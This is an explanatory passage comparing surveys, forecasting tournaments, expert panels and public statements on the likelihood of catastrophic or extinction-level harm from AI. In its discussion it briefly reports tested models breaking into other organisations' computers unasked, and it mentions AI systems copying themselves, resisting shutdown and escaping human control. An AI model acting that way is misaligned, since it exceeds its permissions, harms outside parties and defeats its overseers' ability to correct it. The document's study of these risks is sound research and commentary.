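Most respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. This group made up about a third of all respondents, and more than half of everyone who gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

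Headlines tend to shorten these results to "a 5% chance of human extinction", which overstates them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace lists one weakness of the survey as the inability to tell how much of each answer refers to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part. This matters less for the question of irreversible harm, since the extinction questions specify a permanent outcome whether or not respondents meant literal extinction. The long-run question doesn't specify permanence, so a respondent could call an outcome "extremely bad" and still expect humanity to recover after a century or two.

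### The 85% who did not reply

The main objection to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) is non-response bias, which could be large because 85% of the sample didn't respond. One reader commented that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently if they had.

Grace's simplest reply is that 15% is a normal response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The rate is therefore not a sign of sloppy work, but this has no bearing on bias, because a survey with a normal response rate can still have unrepresentative respondents.

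Her point about the invitation is better. The AI Impacts invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. By contrast, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reprinted the letter used to invite the 100 most cited people in the field to an older survey. In it, Müller and Bostrom told recipients that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. A professor who thought talk of superintelligence silly had a good reason to delete the letter. Müller and Bostrom evidently saw the problem, because they begged for a reply even from people who found the exercise "futile or misguided". The AI Impacts invitation did include the organisers' names and links to earlier waves, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about risk.

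About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. If questions about extinction annoyed researchers enough to make them quit, more should have quit when they reached those questions.

The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, women 66%, highly cited researchers 69% and people in Asia 84%. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for North Americans and Europeans, so the lower response rate in Asia made the overall result slightly understate researchers' concern.

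Grace's best evidence that worried respondents did not inflate the survey's results comes from people who had thought little about the subject. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impact of machines smarter than humans, and some chose "very little" (for example, they could not remember ever thinking about it) or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). This group's median probability for extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. If worried people had pushed the figure up, it should have dropped when AI Impacts left them out. People who had thought a lot about the matter gave a median of 9%, which could be because the risk looks worse on closer inspection or because worried people spend more time thinking about it.

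This rules out the theory that activists produced the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence against the objection that researchers who find the subject tiresome didn't take part, because people who have never thought about AI risk are different from people who have thought about it and dismissed it.

Non-response bias could easily have moved the median answer to the long-run question by a few points, but it would have to be extreme for concern about extremely bad outcomes to be rare in the field. Of those who replied, 58% gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance. If the share among non-respondents were modestly lower, at 48%, the median for the whole field would fall below 5%. Even if only 20% of non-respondents would have given that answer, about a quarter of the whole field would still see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

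### Guesses without a model

Another objection is that AI researchers have no technical basis for such numbers, because knowing how to train models is a different skill from predicting what models will do to society over a century. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at UCL (2026) criticized AI Impacts for treating its respondents as if they had privileged access to the answer, and argued that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

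The survey itself contains good evidence for this criticism. AI Impacts asked some people when machines could outperform humans at every *task*, and others the nearly identical question of when machines could outperform humans in every *occupation*. The first group's forecast for a 50% chance was 2047, and the second group's was 2116. Elsewhere, respondents who had to name a date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who had to give probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years. Forecasts that move by decades when the question is reworded are not very reliable. In another study, college graduates gave a risk of extinction nearly a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages.

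Grace defends collecting the forecasts without claiming that they are reliable. Her reason is that people used to reassure the public by saying that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. In the survey, about a thousand published researchers (38% of 2,704) put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. This refutes the claim whatever the 85% who did not respond think, and whether or not 10% is the right number.

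She also argues that policy rests on guesses about the future in any case, so it should use those of informed people. That is true, but AI researchers are not the only informed group, and forecasters with a track record are another obvious one to ask.

O'Donovan and colleagues also mention that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please a funder, and that much of it went to respondents to broaden the sample. Her stronger defence is probably that the team registered the 2023 analysis in advance and released the anonymised answers, so sceptical readers can check them.

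In the 2023 survey, 55% of the respondents who were asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks are "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" due to misunderstandings of AI research. Evidently, many researchers who see a real chance of disaster also think that other people are worried for bad reasons.

### What UCL asked

O'Donovan and colleagues listed everyone who had posted a paper in any of four AI-related categories of an online research archive between January 2020 and February 2024. In the summer of 2024, they wrote to a random 99,516 of the 165,226 people on the list, offering no payment. The list covered a wider range of researchers than the AI Impacts survey, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. The team published a first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in 2025 and the full analysis in March 2026.

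The survey included many multiple-choice questions and an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up categories, which the team revised. The team then sorted all the answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories.

The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which the team defined as fear of "catastrophic or irreversible harm", ranked sixteenth in a table of 50 categories, at 3.4%, or about 126 people.

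The widely repeated 3% is right, but the category is narrower than it sounds. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One person under the safety heading wrote that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready", where AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can. Many readers would call that a worry about existential risk. Counting every answer under all five headings would give at most 12%, and less if some answers appear under two of them. That total would also include answers that don't express such a worry, such as one under "advanced AI" that just calls AGI "the most interesting one". The true share whose main worry is related to existential risk probably lies between 3% and 12%.

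Reported response rates for the UCL survey also differ. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The 7.6% includes all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire; counting only the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed gives about 4%. The fairest comparison counts only people who finished, which gives about 5% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts. Non-response is therefore a greater concern for the UCL survey. UCL also neither paid respondents nor reported a comparison with non-respondents, and O'Donovan and colleagues concede that there was probably some self-selection.

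In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answered the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". That conclusion is stronger than the open question can support, because the team asked for only one worry. Someone who was most worried about misinformation but also quite concerned about extinction would have written "misinformation".

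O'Donovan and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Their other results only partly support this conclusion. Of their respondents, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, a much higher share than among the British public, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. But 51% also agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. People who expect machines with general human abilities do not hold the normal-technology view as Narayanan and Kapoor defined it.

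### How both results can be true

If every researcher thought AI had a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a 90% chance of filling the internet with convincing misinformation, the AI Impacts survey would report a median risk of catastrophe of 5%. The UCL survey would record only their worry about misinformation, so its figure for existential risk would be zero.

The UCL question measures salience, or how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues. When an open question asks for a single top worry, almost any answer will get a small percentage, which is why even malicious use got only 10.6%. Percentages are also low when respondents choose from a list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 kinds of risk, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got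 26.8%.

The AI Impacts survey that people cite for the 5% figure also asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79%. When the team ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrong came seventh. Wrongly directed AI systems becoming very powerful and reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth. UCL found much the same priorities where the two surveys overlap.

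The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found it contradictory that so many respondents gave extinction a 10% chance without showing extreme concern about it. The complaint is fair. Even a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so a researcher who believed that figure and ranked worries by expected deaths would put extinction far above any other worry. Evidently most don't rank them that way. Some may discount a harm that seems far off or that they can do nothing about. Others may have typed "5" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" and would not bet on that number or plan around it. The UCL result is mild evidence for this last explanation, and a reason not to treat the AI Impacts numbers as firm beliefs.

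The samples also differ, which could affect the results. In UCL's data, 5% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who don't. The second group was much more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). A survey that reaches more people who only use AI in their own field may well include more researchers who don't think AGI is inevitable.

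### Which experts?

Even among ordinary AI researchers, answers vary with who is asked and how. Grace and colleagues' journal paper collects several other surveys. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put a similar long-run question to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, 36% of computational linguistics researchers surveyed agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though humanity might still recover from a catastrophe on that scale. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where people will end up with AI and 17% were pessimistic.

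The differences are much larger when AI safety specialists are included. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts to rate their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, while academics averaged 3.27 and engineers 3.57, both leaning slightly towards agreement. On "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", safety researchers averaged 1.86 and the other two groups about 3.

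Field found some common ground. Overall, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and even the less worried of the other two groups averaged 3.71. Since 43% also agreed that such risks are overstated, at least one respondent in five must have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views, because a person can think that the public debate exaggerates a danger and still want researchers to work on it.

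Field attributes experts' disagreement to beliefs that tend to occur together. In the survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far off to worry about, and this view was closely associated with views on other matters. Field also asked whether future AIs will be mere tools without goals of their own, and found that people who want nobody ever to build AGI were more convinced by the "off-button problem", the argument that an AI system would resist shutdown. Disagreement about the size of the risk thus seems to follow from disagreement about what advanced AI will be like and how soon it will come, so experts who differ on those points are unlikely to agree by discussing probabilities.

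Leaders in AI safety are the most worried. A February 2026 survey of 59 of them found a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for the probability of an existential catastrophe. The median is five times the usual AI Impacts figure.

The higher number deserves some weight because the AI safety leaders who gave it have usually read the arguments closely. Most AI Impacts respondents have not, and only about one in ten called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. But people also tend to go into AI safety because they already think the danger is great, and those who come to think it small have less reason to stay and become leaders. We would therefore expect a high median from this group even if the risk were low. Other AI researchers have a reason to underestimate the risk, since few people like to believe that their life's work could end in disaster. More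 surveys of either group would not remove these biases, and neither group was chosen for skill at forecasting.

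## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Since 2022, researchers have asked superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events, about AI. Most earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. In 2022 they put the chance of an AI catastrophe far lower than specialists did, but by 2026 they considered a smaller AI disaster slightly more likely than specialists did.

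### What a panel adds to a survey

A survey like AI Impacts' takes about 15 minutes, and many of its questions are too vague for anyone to tell later who was right. Tournaments and panels involve fewer people and require much more work from each. The organisers choose members deliberately and define most outcomes precisely enough for an outsider to check whether they happened. Members write out their reasons, debate one another in some studies, and can earn more by being accurate.

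The formula for the reward has to be chosen carefully, or it would encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Under a "proper scoring rule", they do best by stating what they really believe. The classic example is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a penalty of 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p², which is smallest when p is 0.1, the probability they believe.

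Paying forecasters for accuracy works worst for the long-range questions about catastrophe that matter most here. Most of today's forecasters won't be alive to collect a reward in 2100, and nobody could collect one after human extinction. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who said 2% scores only about 0.0004 worse than one who said 0.1%. Payment can improve short-range forecasts, but long-range ones depend mostly on forecasters' good faith.

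Some panels also survey the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests this may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI or other threats, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. They estimated the chances of human extinction and of a global catastrophe, meaning an event in which more than 10% of living people die within five years.

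| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | about 2% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn bonuses for persuading others and for predicting what others would say. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The format may be part of the reason. In comments on the announcement, one participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another had wanted calls because comment threads were bad for exploring disagreements. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

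The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which seems to reflect a general outlook on danger more than special knowledge of AI.

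### Who had been right by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that neither group was more accurate overall. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but their members, taken individually, did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend.

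Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

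That counts in the experts' favour, but less than it seems to, because a general advance in language models would raise all four results together, making them close to one result. The experts also expected faster change in climate technology, but there it made them less accurate. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million.

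Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk a participant saw, so the check did not show whose forecasts for 2100 deserve more trust. The test was weak because participants differed so little in accuracy. More questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

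### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether participants in the tournament had disagreed because they hadn't talked enough. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and could summarise each other's case well by the end.

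The worried group began with a median estimate of a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and finished at 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Neither median represents a wider population, since the institute picked people because they disagreed and recruited the worried group largely through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community.

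Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The gap between the groups came from disagreements about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

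The two groups disagree much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics see a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Many sceptics found their own forecasts of existential catastrophe worryingly high. Citing the 0.12% as expert reassurance without the 30% gives an incomplete picture of the sceptics' views.

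Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But learning the answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of sceptical and worried participants. The sceptics wanted demonstrations and distrusted arguments with many steps. They reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

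Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, later found a similar pattern in economics. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and much less because of how fast they expected AI to improve.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute's largest project on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has run surveys roughly monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts made up of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks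 AI is a normal technology, is a co-author of the study, which makes it hard to dismiss the panel as the work of people worried about AI.

It still has a non-response problem. Of about 4,000 experts on its main sampling lists, roughly 280 (7%) had completed at least one survey by the first report, less than half of AI Impacts' response rate. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that respondents resemble the people they set out to study, and say this leaves the main conclusions unchanged. But weighting can only adjust for characteristics that researchers can look up, so it cannot correct for differences of opinion between otherwise similar experts who joined and those who didn't.

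The ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, was about risk. Forecasters estimated the chance of a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, with the same threshold of 10% of living people, under different assumptions about how far AI will have progressed by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

| AI-caused global catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
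|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts' figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, with no assumption about progress.

The written reasons help explain the fivefold difference by 2100. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting, the old dispute about whether people will get a second chance.

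None of these numbers is a P(doom). Some of the catastrophes in the table would not be existential, because an event that killed more than 800 million people could leave most of humanity alive and perhaps able to rebuild. The question also excludes outcomes in which people permanently lose control of their future without a tenth of them dying.

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each person attributed to AI. Among experts, the median share was about two thirds in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow scenario.

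The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Society recovers from plane crashes that kill more than 50 people, so an event could meet this threshold without being irreversible. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

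The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expected little change in the number of authoritarian states among the top ten. Experts were not asked whether such regimes would last, which is what would make the harm irreversible.

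### The scenarios against the world of December 2026

The weight that the 2% and the 10% deserve depends on which scenario the world is in. In the slow scenario, as Karger and colleagues summarise it, AI at the end of 2030 is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It outperforms all freelance software engineers, shortens years of research to months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do something only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do.

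Critics objected to this scale as soon as the panel's first results appeared. Bouchard (2025) argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that even the slow scenario assumed enormous progress, so people who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the panel, replied that forecasters only had to pick the scenario that fitted best, and that some of them thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

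The institute corrected its wording after a second complaint. The panel had asked what share of its members would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute had reported the answers (23% for rapid, 28% for slow) as if they were probabilities.

A year later, the slow scenario looks out of date in the areas where AI is strongest. Its full text says that in 2030 AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems" and that scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely human work. But agents already finish many day-long software tasks, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which a mathematics institute chose in 2000 as the field's most important unsolved questions. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven by 2040,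 and a quarter of the experts gave it less than 30%.

The world is not in the rapid scenario either, partly because AI is not reliable enough. In May 2026, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people about three hours, which is impressive but far from enough to replace every freelance engineer. A proof in number theory also isn't evidence that a robot can work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

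Most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress and have been catching up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of its panel, in which most experts expected AI to be good for the United States. Their median forecast for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but a Mythos result of 3.1 hours was out before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

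The 2% figure from the ninth wave therefore deserves little weight as a single estimate. The 10% figure may be more accurate if progress continues at this pace, but only if the experts are better at judging what rapid progress would do than how soon it would come, which nobody has been able to test.

### The Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts rate a question anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2026, reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. They judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years on a scale that ended in "catastrophic". If organisations and governments carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%. The figure was highest, at 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities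 such as deception or weapons design. With practical safety measures in place, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

In a press release from the University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers helped run the study, Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech called the estimates incredibly worrying. They are less alarming given how broadly the study defined "catastrophic". An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. Such a collapse might be irreversible, but a $100 billion loss need not be. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, so an expert who added up several years of AI-assisted fraud could reach the threshold without imagining any single disaster.

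The study acknowledges that its thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes to them could move a risk across the 10% line. The risks also cannot be added together. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but they overlap heavily. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, would belong under at least two headings.

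The results are also hard to reconcile with the forecasts of the institute's panel. Its experts gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% for a single kind of risk over about the same period, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. This may be partly because the Delphi figures are means, not medians, and include political and social harm. The Delphi study is better evidence of which risks experts rank highest than of how likely any of them is.

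### Asking the machines

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about how likely future AI advances are to cause extinction or a similar outcome. The median answer was 10%, twice the human researchers' median. The models' answers also varied far less, with the middle 90% running from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. In 88% of answers, the model named loss of control as the most likely cause.

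The models' answers are weak evidence about the risk itself, as Kauk stresses, because the 241 answers are not independent. Developers train their models on much of the same human writing, probably including the published results of this survey, and then adjust how the models respond. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Models that average the same sources should agree closely whether the true risk is 0.1% or 50%. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates.

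More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk leaves open whether this reflects some understanding of what such systems can do, since it could as easily come from differences in training. The study's clearest lesson is that people who ask a chatbot how dangerous AI is may come away thinking that experts roughly agree on 10%, when they don't.

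The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), which began in September 2026, makes more serious use of AI for this purpose. Every week, several leading models search the web, read sources and produce new forecasts of catastrophic risk, with reasons. There is some reason to trust AI forecasters on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to less ordinary questions. Among the people in the 2022 tournament, skill at short-range questions was unrelated to beliefs about 2100.

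## Public warnings and reassurances from people who build AI

Unlike survey respondents, who all answer the same questions, people who speak publicly about AI choose what to say and when. They may know things that surveys don't capture, such as what colleagues say in private or how an unreleased model behaves. They may also benefit from what they say, since many of them own shares in the companies that build AI. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to, and much of what people have said publicly since then refers to those incidents.

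### What the joint statements asked people to accept

Since 2015, people in the field have signed several joint statements about AI that differ greatly in what signatories had to accept.

| Statement | What signatories had to accept | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015, open letter | AI has great promise and some pitfalls | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial |
| March 2023, pause letter | The danger justifies interrupting the work | A pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4 |
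| May 2023, extinction statement | Extinction from AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority | No particular measure |
| October 2025, superintelligence statement | Nobody should build superintelligence yet | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* | AI may improve faster than people can understand or control it | American support for developing tools to slow AI down |

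The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, but none of them signed the pause letter or the call for a ban. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the pause, but Elon Musk was almost the only company leader who did. Executives were evidently more willing to warn of an enormous danger than to accept a limit on their own work.

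Signatories did not have to give a probability for any of the statements. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign the May 2023 sentence as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how likely the signatories think a catastrophe is. Signatories also have different reasons for signing. Nolan (2025) quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who supported the call for a ban because superintelligence would be a power "that we could neither understand nor control".

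In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading developers warned that AI could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down, not a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

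The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on the first day and counted 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By that evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to rough figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Staff who had not signed did not necessarily disagree, since some may not have seen the statement by then. People who worry about AI have tended to choose Anthropic, so when its staff describe what "the people building AI" believe, they may be describing the most worried part of the industry.

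Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause extinction, thought the wording far too soft. He compared it to a joint statement by engineers who fear that a bridge will collapse but begin by praising the better commutes. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer people. The signatories held a wide range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Gao's colleague Vie McCoy also signed, but opposes stopping and looks forward to a future with many superintelligences.

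### The warnings of September 2026

One of the signatories was Jacob Coxon, who worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In the second week of September he resigned with a long post on X, writing that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent about three years in research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of his resignation.

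Coxon also wrote that his fellow developers sincerely think AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. The post passed 150 million views within days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026), and a Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop".

Coxon's account is better evidence of what his colleagues believe than of whether they are right. Two people who still worked at Anthropic soon supported his account of those beliefs, and both are quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly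 on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He said that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

Only Hubinger gave a number, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with the 10% that the typical researcher gave in AI Impacts' 2022 survey when asked about losing control of AI. The two figures are for very different risks, because the survey question had no deadline and also counted permanent disempowerment, whereas Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years.

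Paul Christiano supported Coxon from outside the companies. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at a US government institute. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". None of the others said so explicitly that the harm would be irreversible, or expected it so soon. On September 9, VandeHei and Allen had told readers that nobody was warning of an imminent threat, which was no longer true a day later.

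OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) took this as a sign that the industry was coming to agree on a slowdown. But two days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Pachocki wanted voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for everyone, which did not quite contradict OpenAI's decision, but the company had not changed its behaviour much.

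### Amodei's call to slow down

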